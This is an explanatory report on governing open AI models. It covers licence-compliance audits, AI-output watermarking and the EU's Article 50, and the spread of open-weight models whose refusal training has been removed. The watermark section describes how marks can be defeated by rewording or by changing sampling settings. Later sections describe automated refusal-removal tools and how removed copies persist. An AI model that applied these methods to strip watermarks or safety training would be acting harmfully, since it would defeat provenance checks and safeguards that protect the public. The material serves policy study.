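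In 2025, McDuff and colleagues found that 12.1% of licensed models had licences with use restrictions, while 61.5% had open-source licences. They describe this as increasing adoption. The number of models with use restrictions had nearly doubled since the earlier count, to about 79,000 of 650,000, but their share had halved. An audit that classified licences differently put the share at 19.0% in April 2025, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

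*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. It found that 61.4% had permissive licences and 21.2% referred to an acceptable-use policy.

Several large developers have changed their minds about restricting how their models are used. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Stable Diffusion went from a restricted licence to an open-source one, then back to a restricted one. On 2 April 2026 Google released Gemma 4, the first Gemma without custom terms, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says developers can now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service".

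Google gave convenience as the reason, but competition probably also mattered. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of Chae and colleagues' sample, were already mostly available under the Apache licence. A company choosing between two similar models has a reason to prefer the one whose licence its lawyers already understand. Google did not say that it had stopped worrying about misuse or that the old terms had failed.

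### Following licences into 140,000 projects

The largest check on compliance is *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, in which Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from models to the software that uses them. It had four steps:

1. They collected licence data for 1.6 million models and chose the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes".
2. They searched GitHub for Python code that named one of these models, and analysed the structure of the code to confirm that it loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left about 140,000 projects.
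3. They scanned each project for licences and sorted them into categories. One category, "machine-learning licences", covers RAIL and similar terms.
4. They compared each model's category with the project's, using a table of which combinations are compatible.

By this standard, 128,568 of the 362,424 links between a model and a project (35.5%) broke the model's terms. In 84.9% of those cases, the model had a machine-learning licence and the project had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with a machine-learning licence led to a project that also had one.

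Since nearly all of those projects dropped the category, the 35.5% mostly reflects how many projects use restricted models. If half of them switched to Apache-licensed models, the rate would fall sharply even if no one became more careful.

The 0.4% is also close to the share expected if developers ignored the model's licence, because machine-learning licences made up 0.2% of all licences in the projects. Copyleft licences had more influence. They made up 6.3% of the projects' licences, but 25.3% of links from copyleft models led to copyleft projects.

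### What counts as dropping the terms

Releasing a project under a permissive licence does not always breach the licence of the model it uses. Many programs do not include the model itself, only a line of code that downloads it from Hugging Face, where the original terms still appear. The author of such a program can release her own code under the MIT licence without claiming to relicense the model, and arguably has not distributed the model. Jewitt and colleagues reply that machine-learning licences commonly require an application to include the original terms even when its own code has a different licence. But comparing licence categories is a crude way to check whether an application includes those terms.

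The result also depends heavily on the table of compatible licences. The same links gave a violation rate of 3.2% with a table from the European Commission's licensing tool and 1.1% with one from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues explain that these older tables leave out use restrictions. That is a good reason to prefer their table for this purpose, but their main figure still depends on their own reading of what the restrictions require.

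None of these figures measures misuse. A recipe app can omit the bans without harming anyone, and a surveillance company could copy them into its licence and then ignore them. Omitting the bans matters mainly because the next user may never learn that they exist.

### Ignorance or defiance?

An MIT licence that omits a model's use restrictions does not show whether the developer never read the model's licence or rejects such restrictions on principle. Jewitt and colleagues suggest convenience, limited awareness, platform defaults and open-source culture as causes, but they did not ask developers for their reasons. Their software could find a compatible licence in 86.4% of the conflicts, so compliance was usually possible, though this does not show that developers wanted to comply.

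One way to separate the two is to look at terms that hardly anyone opposes. The MIT and Apache licences allow every use and require only that people keep the licence text and copyright notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, found that 96.5% of datasets and 95.8% of models labelled with a permissive licence lacked the full licence text. Of the applications using models with complete notices, only 5.75% preserved them.

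No developer subculture objects to copying a short notice, so widespread neglect must have another cause, probably platform design. On Hugging Face, a developer can declare a licence by filling in a field, while GitHub users customarily add a licence file. In the same audit, 74.2% of the GitHub applications had complete paperwork for their own code. Developers seem able to follow licensing customs that a site has made routine, so ignorance and convenience explain most of the missing RAIL terms better than principle does.

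Copies and adaptations of the models themselves are a stricter test, because their makers clearly redistribute something derived from the original. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models and compared the licences of 320,065 with those of the models they came from. The licence differed in 14.98% of pairs, or about 48,000. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences, such as those of Gemma, Llama and OpenRAIL, to permissive or copyleft ones. When models derived from Gemma changed licence, they most often switched to Apache or MIT, even though Google required that every recipient get a copy of its agreement.

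About 85% of these developers kept the original licence, a far higher share than among the application developers. Laufer and colleagues interpret the changes as a sign that pressure towards openness outweighs fear of legal action. But the drift towards Apache could also come from developers who accept a template and pick a familiar licence, without objecting to restrictions. The same data fit this explanation, since descriptions of adapted models were about half as long as those of the originals, and about 30% contained phrases indicating that software had written them.

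Some people know the terms and break them, including some makers of models with refusals removed. To find out how common this is, researchers could write to a random sample of developers who left out the terms and count how many restore them.

### The deepfake developers

Interviews can reveal motives that don't appear in licence files. Deepfake software, which swaps faces in images or video, has been on GitHub for years. DeepNude, a program shared there in 2019, made fake nude images and worked only on pictures of women, according to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023).

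David Gray Widder and colleagues interviewed contributors to an open-source deepfake project for a 2022 paper, *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*. Freedom zero, the principle that users may run a program for any purpose, was central to how these developers understood their responsibilities. A developer who accepts it can regret a harmful use without feeling responsible for it or entitled to prevent it. The contributors also tended to believe that technology is neutral and that someone else would build the software if they did not.

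Widder and colleagues distinguish harm that comes from how software is built from harm that comes from how people use it. Open-source projects deal well with the first kind because anyone can inspect the code and report a fault, but they have few tools against the second. A project that imposes strict rules may lose users to a copy without those rules, a problem that *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) also highlights in its summary of the interviews.

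That fear of copies makes it hard to tell whether developers object to restrictions on principle or think they can't enforce them. A developer who claims to have no right to restrict users may partly mean that restrictions wouldn't work. The study also covers a single project, and people who thought deepfake software should not exist were unlikely to contribute to it. It shows how developers can reason from freedom zero to a narrow view of their own responsibility, but not how many of the developers in the licence audits think that way.

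### Would a court enforce the bans?

Henderson and Lemley, of Princeton and Stanford, doubt that US courts would enforce most of these terms. A copyright licence gives permission to do something that copyright law would otherwise forbid. If nobody owns copyright in a model's weights, users do not need permission, and ignoring the licence does not infringe copyright. US copyright requires a human author, but an automated training process produces the weights. A court might also regard the weights as purely functional, and copyright does not protect functional things.

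The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose Ann accepts a model's terms, downloads the model and posts a copy without the terms. Ben then downloads Ann's copy. Ann may have broken her promise to pass on the bans, but the developer can't sue Ben for breach because he never agreed to them. Omitting the terms is therefore a legal problem as well as a sign of carelessness, since it can leave the developer unable to enforce them against later users. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright law lets anyone copy.

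The same argument weakens copyleft, the FSF's preferred remedy, because copyleft also relies on copyright. If copyright doesn't cover weights, a copyleft licence cannot oblige anyone to share an altered model. The licence would still apply to the accompanying source code.

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms, despite plenty of opportunities. Many people had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, although its licence forbids this. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued companies that had altered open models to make such images, but the models' developers did not sue. Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of Llama in 2023, then gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the notices.

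Developers also rarely know when someone breaks a licence's rules. McDuff and colleagues (2025) note that software can detect which model a program uses but not easily what the program does with it. They want better tools for tracking how models are used, and warn that without them people may grow cynical about the licences.

McDuff and colleagues (2024) defend RAIL by arguing that its terms deter misuse without lawsuits, because corporations employ lawyers to make sure they comply with what they sign. The history of DVDs supports this, since free copying programs circulated for a decade while a judge stopped RealNetworks from selling one. But the studios had sued repeatedly, and terms that nobody enforces may stop deterring companies. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), a co-author of the licences, presents them as a social institution that could set future norms for sharing AI responsibly. The 0.4%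 figure is discouraging, although norms can take longer than three years to form.

Some lawyers have suggested, more narrowly, that bans on loosely defined harms are too vague to have any legal effect. In *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?* (2023), Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, asks which rule of law says so. His challenge does not resolve the copyright problem, and he also had doubts about the drafting. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), he wondered whether the licence's drafters meant to go after misuse or mainly to express ethical concern.

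Some models, such as Qwen, combine an Apache licence with a separate use policy. Chae and colleagues point out that the two conflict, because Apache grants broad rights without conditions on use. US courts are also sceptical of terms that a user never accepted and could reach only through a link. Chae and colleagues propose new licences for open-weight models, with the use policy included in the licence itself.

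Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful uses directly. California's AI Transparency Act combines legislation with licensing. It requires providers to include a licence term that licensees keep a model's ability to mark its output as AI-generated, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed it. The licensee must then stop using the model. Because that duty comes from a statute, it should not depend on who owns the weights.

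Companies that host their models can respond to misuse more simply, by closing the user's account. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer who had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, then a US presidential candidate. Google kept this power when it changed Gemma's licence. According to a reply to Dawid_M in *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, people who use Gemma 4 through Google's servers must still follow the prohibited-use policy, unlike those who download the weights.

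## Watermarks and labels on AI output

Companies that host their models can also mark what the models produce. A watermark is a pattern placed in AI output that software can detect to identify its origin. Other labels are stored with the content, such as in a file's metadata (details like a picture's date). Marking lets other people find out where a picture or text came from, but it doesn't stop anyone from making it. The person who used the AI seldom benefits from this, and may be worse off if readers think less of AI work.

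### Marks in images and files

The simplest invisible watermark is added after a picture is generated. A program changes chosen pixels by amounts too small to see, and a detector programmed to check those pixels reads the pattern back. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes a sturdier but slower version that hides the pattern in the mathematical form that image compression uses.

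Developers can also add the mark during generation. Many image generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture over many steps. If the starting noise contains a known pattern, a detector can estimate that noise from the picture and check it for the pattern.

Signed metadata leaves the picture alone. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its users include Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers. It works in three steps:

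1. The program that makes the file computes a fingerprint of its contents.
2. It writes a note saying which tool made the file, adds the fingerprint, and signs the note with a secret key.
3. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, then recompute the fingerprint to see whether the contents have changed.

Such a note is hard to forge, but screenshots don't preserve it, and social networks often strip metadata to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy. A valid note is therefore good evidence of where a file came from, but its absence doesn't indicate the file's origin.

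### Counting green words

Plain text has no pixels to alter and often no metadata, so a text watermark has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking at random among several plausible candidates. In a 2023 paper, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a way to put a watermark in these choices. Adobe describes their method as one of the foundational approaches.

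Before the model chooses each word, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green word. The split changes at every step, so no word is always green and a reader sees nothing odd. Someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words.

Text whose writer knew nothing of the lists should be about half green. If g of n words are green, the standard test is

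z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Suppose 140 of 200 words are green, where chance would give 100. Then

z = 40 / √50 ≈ 5.7.

Fewer than one unmarked text in 100 million would score that high. Because a 20-word passage contains so few choices, the same share of green words (14 of 20) gives only z = 4/√5 ≈ 1.8, which about 6% of unmarked passages would match or exceed.

Predictable text has the same problem at any length. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia* where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Forced words like this are green half the time by chance. If 100 of the 200 words are forced and the other 100 are still 70% green, the total is 50 + 70 = 120 and z drops to 2.8. A piece of code might leave only 20 free choices out of 200, which gives 90 + 14 = 104 green words and z ≈ 0.6, indistinguishable from chance.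 The model can still choose freely in comments and variable names, but the programming language determines much of the rest.

Editing the original 200 words by replacing every fourth one also cuts z to about 2.8, because each new word changes the lists for the word after it. About three in a thousand unmarked texts score at least that high, so a university that treated 2.8 as proof would wrongly accuse some honest students.

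### The step that users could delete

In August 2022, Stability AI and its partners released the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion and the code to run it. The official program made a picture and then passed it to a separate open-source library, which added an invisible watermark. Anyone who could read the program could find that step and delete it.

Most users never had to remove the watermark themselves. Many ran the image model through interfaces written by volunteers, which offered more features than the official program, and popular ones made the watermark optional or left it out. Developers and users complained that the watermark slightly reduced image quality and required installing another piece of software. Some also disliked having a hidden mark in pictures they had made on their own computers.

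Convenience could explain most of this, even if no one objected on principle. The loss of quality was small, but maintainers of free interfaces gained nothing by accepting it and faced no penalty for refusing. A few maintainers then decided for everyone who used their software, much as one volunteer reversed GitHub's telemetry default for users of Nix. Those users can't all be counted as opponents of watermarks, since many probably never knew there had been one.

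Researchers responded by trying to build the mark into the model. In 2023 a team from Meta and the French institute Inria published Stable Signature, which retrains the decoder, the last part of the generator, to produce pictures that already contain the watermark, so there is no separate watermarking step to delete. Rijsbosch and colleagues think that marks made during generation could be valuable for open-source models. *EU AI Act*, JD Supra's summary of the first draft of a European code on marking, reports a similar suggestion that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training.

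Building a watermark into the image decoder makes it harder to remove, but a person with the weights can still retrain or replace the decoder. Stable Diffusion users were already swapping decoders to get better faces, and would have removed a built-in mark by accident. In 2024 another group showed that further training could remove Stable Signature's mark with little loss of quality. Once one person has removed the mark, anyone can use the altered copy, as with models whose refusal training has been removed. A built-in mark would still have covered the many people who never change anything, whom Stable Diffusion's original watermark failed to cover.

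### The watermark OpenAI held back

OpenAI did not need users' cooperation to watermark ChatGPT's output, because ChatGPT runs on the company's own servers. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, outlined a text watermark in 2022, and engineers built one. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the watermark had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough texts, but OpenAI had not released it.

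OpenAI asked ChatGPT users what they would do if it added a watermark and a rival did not. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less. In another survey OpenAI commissioned, people around the world supported a tool to detect AI text by four to one. These results are compatible, since most people read far more text than they generate and might want to know whether AI wrote it without wanting to reveal their own use of AI.

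*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya et al., 2026) cites the possible fall in usage as one of several reported reasons for the decision. OpenAI also said publicly that people could defeat the watermark by having another model reword the text, and that marking might stigmatise those who rely on AI to write in a second language. Both concerns are reasonable. But the survey asked about a company acting alone, and what users say they will do is weak evidence of what they do. If every large provider marked its text, most of those users would have no better alternative, which is an argument for making watermarking compulsory.

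Companies that offer image generators faced the same incentives. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used generators and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and only 8% adequately labelled deepfakes (realistic fakes of people, places or events). They explain that providers want to sell pictures with no sign of AI, although companies that train models also have a reason to favour marks, since training on AI-generated pictures can make a model worse. The study came out in 2025, before the European rules applied, so it measured what companies did without them. The 8% figure also depends on a strict reading of the law, under which a visible label counted only if it was in the picture itself.

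### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Organisations must visibly label any deepfakes they publish. They must also visibly label AI text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or an editor controls it.

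To avoid disruption, the European Union gave providers whose systems were already on the market four more months, until 2 December, to mark their output. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that a company that does not mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

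The AI Act exempts much open-source AI from its other duties, but not from the duty to mark AI output. The European Commission (2026) explains in its July guidelines that Article 50 covers open-source systems, but not a model or component on its own. Somebody who only uploads weights therefore has no duty to mark output, though the Commission encourages it. A volunteer who builds the same weights into a free image app and offers it under her own name probably does. If the law had applied in 2022, the duty would have fallen on the people who wrote Stable Diffusion's interfaces.

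National authorities do most of the enforcement of Article 50, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. They will find it easier to contact Google than an anonymous maintainer, so the rules may go unenforced against such maintainers. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties under the article. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, notes that companies signing the accompanying code of practice must include terms that forbid users from stripping metadata. Like use-restricted licences, these terms are hard to enforce, because the company rarely sees what happens to a file after a user saves it.

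### Claude's watermark

Anthropic signed the code in July, along with about 190 other organisations. On 11 August it announced that new Claude models would mark their output worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*). By 3 December it had extended text watermarks to its older models, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Pictures and other supported files get C2PA metadata.

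In several respects Claude's marking goes further than the law demands.

| Output | Does Article 50 require a mark? | What Claude does |
|---|---|---|
| A summary, or a rewrite that changes style and meaning | Yes | Marks it |
| A translation | No | Marks it, because Claude chooses every word |
| Corrected grammar and spelling | No | Marks only the corrections, often too few to detect |
| Source code | No | Marks the few free choices, such as wording in comments |

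The difference probably arises because the watermark operates inside the model, whichever product the text comes from. To leave translations unmarked, the model would need a reliable way to distinguish them from essays. Limiting the marks by region raises a similar problem. Raschka, who teaches machine learning, asked why Anthropic didn't limit them to European users, since the method requires no retraining. Anthropic answered that it doesn't yet have a durable way to apply them by region.

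The first announcement called the watermark "imperceptible" but did not explain how it worked. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a research group's blog, describes academics asking whether the watermark consisted of hidden characters that a simple search could remove. Three days later Anthropic published an explanation. The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that descends from Aaronson's proposal and works differently from the green list.

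Suppose the model gives "overcast" a 60% chance of being the next word and "grey" 40%. A green list would change those chances, perhaps to 50% each if "grey" were on the list. Aaronson's family of methods keeps the original chances but changes how the word is drawn. In a simplified version, the key and the last few words produce a number from 1 to 100 that looks random. The model writes "overcast" if the number is 60 or less, and "grey" otherwise. Over many sentences the two words appear as often as before, but someone with the key can check whether the choices match the numbers it produces. SynthID-Text does this with a kind of knockout tournament between words the model has proposed.

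### Does it make the writing worse?

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, at first believed Anthropic's claim that its watermark would not change the quality of Claude's writing, so he guessed that the company was hiding invisible characters in the text. *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Gruber, 2026) argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a tool that picks words for any reason other than how well they fit makes the text worse. Gruber compares the watermark to a coin that lands on green slightly more than half the time.

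That comparison fits the green list better than the method Anthropic describes. Even without a watermark, Claude picks at random among good words, so if "overcast" and "grey" really differ in quality, it will sometimes pick the worse one. Gruber's complaint about synonyms is therefore mostly about random choice. One drawback of the watermark is that a fixed key can make repeated answers to the same question more alike, though someone who reads only one answer wouldn't notice.

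The measurements also support Anthropic. CEPA, a policy research centre, reports that Google tested SynthID-Text on almost 20 million Gemini responses and that users rated the watermarked answers as highly as the others. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality, and Anthropic says its internal tests found none. However, thumbs-up ratings are a crude measure of prose and might miss a loss that would bother a careful stylist. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, describes a long argument among Gruber's readers over how to define quality, let alone measure it. Keyvan thinks models' writing had already become much worse as companies concentrated on code.

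Kalina Bontcheva, a professor at the University of Sheffield who co-chaired the drafting of the European code, concedes some loss in very short texts. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, summarises her account of a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, discussed with the main providers. She helped write the rules, so she is hardly neutral, but statistical detection also starts to work well at about that length.

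Gruber's second argument is that the watermark serves somebody other than the user. He accepts that a model trades quality against speed and cost, because he benefits from all three. On this view, a tool should work only for its user, so a watermark would be an intrusion even if tests showed that it did not reduce quality. Opponents of DRM object to locks for much the same reason, although Claude, unlike a DVD player, runs on a computer that the user does not own.

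### Cancellations and workarounds

Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* reports that many users announced they were cancelling their subscriptions. Some feared that readers who detected a mark would assume Claude had done all the work when it had only helped. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the same problem for press officers who use Claude to tidy up a release that a person drafted. Nobody has published a count of cancellations, so it is impossible to say whether they came near the 30% in OpenAI's survey.

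Google had been marking Gemini's text since 2024, as Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* points out, with far less protest. If people objected only to the technique, Gemini's users should have been just as angry. Anthropic told its customers about the watermark directly, took three days to explain how it worked, and has many customers who write for a living. It had also apologised two months earlier for hiding a limit in Fable 5. Any of these could account for the difference. Microsoft's and Google's experiences with telemetry in Go suggest that the announcement matters a great deal.

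Programmers had less to lose than writers. Article 50 doesn't cover source code, and a watermark has little room in it anyway.

Removing the mark isn't difficult. Users can't reach the servers where Anthropic applies it, but they receive the marked text and can edit it. Raschka suggests having a model without a watermark rephrase the text, and an open-weight model on a laptop would do. He warns that the result may read worse, because the user doesn't know which words carry the pattern and has to change many of them. An easier way on six older Claude models is for a developer to change the settings that control how randomly the model picks words, which Anthropic warns in its documentation may make the mark unreliable.

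Removing the watermark from one text doesn't help anyone else remove theirs, unlike cracking a film or removing a model's refusals, which one person can do and then share the result. A removal tool could spread, but each user would still have to run it, and people willing to submit Claude's first draft without reading it probably wouldn't bother.

### Credit lines in code

Developers have a much simpler way to label AI-written code. The message they attach to each commit, a saved set of changes to a project, can name an AI tool as co-author. No European rule requires this. The label works even when the code contained too few free choices for a statistical watermark.

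*The AI Attribution Paradox*, a 2025 study of 14,300 GitHub commits, found that nearly all mentioned an AI tool but only 29.5% gave it explicit credit. About 80% of commits involving Claude credited it, compared with 9% for GitHub's Copilot. Commits with explicit credit drew about a fifth more questions and comments from other developers, and the tone of these responses was neutral overall.

The ninefold difference in disclosure between Claude's users and Copilot's probably reflects the tools' defaults more than the users' honesty. Claude Code often writes the commit message itself and by default adds a line naming Claude as co-author. Copilot began as a tool that suggested code in an editor, and developers wrote the message themselves. As with telemetry, most people seem to keep the default unless they have a reason to change it. Those who dislike the credit line can turn it off in the settings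 or delete it from the message, which may be why it has caused far less argument than Claude's prose.

The 29.5% figure does not measure how many developers disclose AI help, because almost every commit in the sample mentions AI. The sample leaves out people who used AI without saying so, and nobody knows how many there are. Some have good reason to keep quiet, since a few projects ban AI-written code. Voluntary labels are most useful between people who trust each other, for instance when a contributor wants a reviewer to check the AI-written parts more carefully. Someone who intends to deceive the reviewer will leave the label out.

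### Privacy and the case for provenance

Privacy advocates have encountered hidden marks before. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded a pattern of tiny yellow dots that some colour laser printers added to every page. The dots encoded the printer's serial number and the time of printing, and most owners did not know about them. Authorities can use marks like these to trace someone who has leaked a document.

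Anthropic says that neither Claude's watermark nor its key contains anything about the user, the organisation or the conversation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, marking likewise focuses on how someone made the content, "not on who created the content", and has to comply with data protection law. If an employee had Claude rewrite an anonymous complaint, the watermark would reveal that she had used Claude, but the rewriting would also disguise her own style.

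A provider could later give each customer a different watermark key, making text traceable to that customer, and the text would look no different. Russ Cox could point critics of Go's telemetry to its public source code. Anthropic cannot offer the same reassurance about its watermark, because outsiders cannot see its servers or its key. They have to rely on the company's word and the threat of a European fine.

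C2PA notes raise a different concern, since the standard allows a publisher to include a name or a place. But the signer decides what to include. Eric Hughes wanted people to be able to prove who they were by signature when they chose to, as a photographer does when she signs her pictures so that newspapers can trust them. If platforms began to treat every unsigned picture as suspect, a witness with reason to stay anonymous would have to risk her safety to be believed.

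On the other side are the people who view pictures and read text they didn't make. A voter who sees a fake recording of a candidate, or a fact-checker with an hour to trace a photograph, has an interest in knowing that a machine produced it but had no say in the generator's settings. Marks help them most against careless or casual fakes, which are probably the majority, and do little against a propagandist who runs an unmarked open-weight model. A missing mark therefore doesn't show that a human made something, and Anthropic warns against treating it as proof.

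This modest benefit seems to justify a mark that identifies nobody and does not make the prose worse. The greater risk to ordinary users is in how others interpret a detected mark. Detection cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and CEPA points out that many people work in English as an additional language and use AI to improve it. They could face suspicion for using help that a native speaker would not need.

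They also can't check their own work. Anthropic offers a public tool for reading the notes on files, but in early December its text detector was open only to approved organisations, including regulators, news media, researchers and educational institutions. One reason for caution is that anyone trying to evade a public detector could keep rewording a text until the mark disappeared. But the restriction also means that a student can't test her essay before she hands it in, although her university can apply for permission to test it.

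## Open-weight models with their refusals removed

Refusal training gives weaker protection than a text watermark once a model's weights are public. Other people can then undo the training and share the result, whereas anyone who wants to avoid a watermark has to rework each text separately. A refusal-removed model is an altered copy that no longer declines the requests its developer judged harmful. Its makers often call it "uncensored", which implies that the refusals were imposed on the user.

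### GPT-2 and the LLaMA leak

Before models had refusals to remove, developers were already arguing about whether to publish weights. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible prose, but published only its smallest version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. Over the next nine months it released larger versions one at a time while watching for misuse, an approach it called staged release.

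Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also built a copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He believed that information should be free, but he decided against publishing after talking to OpenAI and others. GPT-2 did not worry him much, but he thought that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model and that developers needed a habit of caution before then.

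In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the weights as a torrent on the forum 4chan, and volunteers soon had LLaMA running on laptops. Like GPT-2, LLaMA had no refusal training, so the leak bypassed only Meta's limit on who could have the model. Llama 2, which almost anyone could download from July 2023, was trained to refuse some requests, and users soon complained about the refusals.

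### Hartford's defence

Eric Hartford, a software engineer who makes models with their refusals removed, published the best-known defence of such models in May 2023. He argued that popular models reflected the outlook of their American makers, and that people with other cultures and politics deserved models of their own. He also said that refusals got in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with evil characters. He wrote that his computer should do what he wanted, and that anyone adding different restrictions needed an unrestricted model to start from.

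The argument about ownership resembles the one opponents of DRM make. The last argument is less absolute, since it accepts restrictions chosen by whoever deploys the model. Hartford has advised people to add their own restrictions before offering one of his models to the public.

A model that Perplexity, an AI search company, published in February 2025 illustrates the argument about culture well. Perplexity had retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Anyone who welcomes that version accepts that a developer's refusals can be wrong, but it doesn't follow that refusing to help with ransomware is wrong.

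### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic misuse. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Early drafts also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

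Open-source developers objected that nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers, or guarantee that a stranger won't remove the safeguards. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, responded with amendments. The shutdown duty would apply only to copies under the developer's control, and anyone who spent more than $10 million altering a model would become responsible for the new version.

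Many opponents were not satisfied. Jeremy Howard, who later criticised the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5, argued that the law should regulate products that use a model, not the release of weights. Few hobbyists would spend $100 million on training, but hobbyists depended on companies that did, and they feared that Meta would stop publishing its weights. Meta, OpenAI and several venture capital firms also opposed the bill, so it is unclear how much the campaign would have achieved through norms without commercial support.

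Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his reasons was that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### Counting refusal-removed models

People most often alter smaller models. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues at the security firm 10a Labs counted models with their refusals removed and found that 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. A model of that size runs on a good laptop and costs far too little to train for SB 1047 to have covered it.

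The researchers searched Hugging Face for material published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used search terms in English, Chinese and Japanese, and also went through everything that 15 prolific producers had uploaded. This gave 17,727 candidates. An AI model then sorted them and discarded 30.3% as irrelevant, which left 12,360:

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Original refusal-removed models | 3,471 |
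| Compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers | 8,164 |
| Blends with other models | 547 |
| Datasets classed as malicious | 178 |

The sorting is the weakest part of the method. The AI model made a single pass and no person checked a sample of its decisions, so its error rate is unknown. The search also missed private collections and Chinese sites such as ModelScope.

Making an original used to take some knowledge of how language models work inside, until a developer released a program in November 2025 that automated the job. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

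The program accounted for 54% of the originals in early 2026, or roughly 183 a month. The remaining 155 or so a month were still well above the earlier 89, so automation probably explains around three-quarters of the increase. The rest may reflect more models to alter and more interest in altering them. The number of producers rose from about 640 to at least 1,055, most of whom had published only one model.

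A much smaller group makes most of the compressed copies, which make the modified models easy to run. Three accounts made 52% of these copies, and the largest takes requests from the public. Only 24% of the people who remove refusals also publish copies, so the two groups are mostly separate, and Garcia and colleagues saw no sign that they coordinate.

### Why deleting a model rarely removes it

A site that wants to get rid of a refusal-removed model has to find every copy. Suppose its moderators have a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. On average an original has 2.4 compressed copies. With an original and two copies, the chance of finding all three is

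0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

Popular models have more copies than that. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800, or more than nine each. With an original and nine copies, the chance of finding them all is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

So about two times in three, at least one copy stays up, and anyone can copy it again. Removing the others then achieves little, as the darknet argument predicts for films. Hugging Face's moderators also cannot reach copies on other sites and private hard drives.

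Garcia and colleagues point out that copying is a bottleneck in the supply because it is concentrated in a few accounts. A site that acted against three accounts would affect more models than one that pursued a thousand producers. One of the three, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. They say copies of its models remain elsewhere but give no figure, so it is unclear how much harder those models became to find.

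In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that reproduce the likeness of real people, after payment companies pressured it. Users had been using these models to make sexual images of women without their consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users saved the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. They gave the files generic names and built a separate website to index them.

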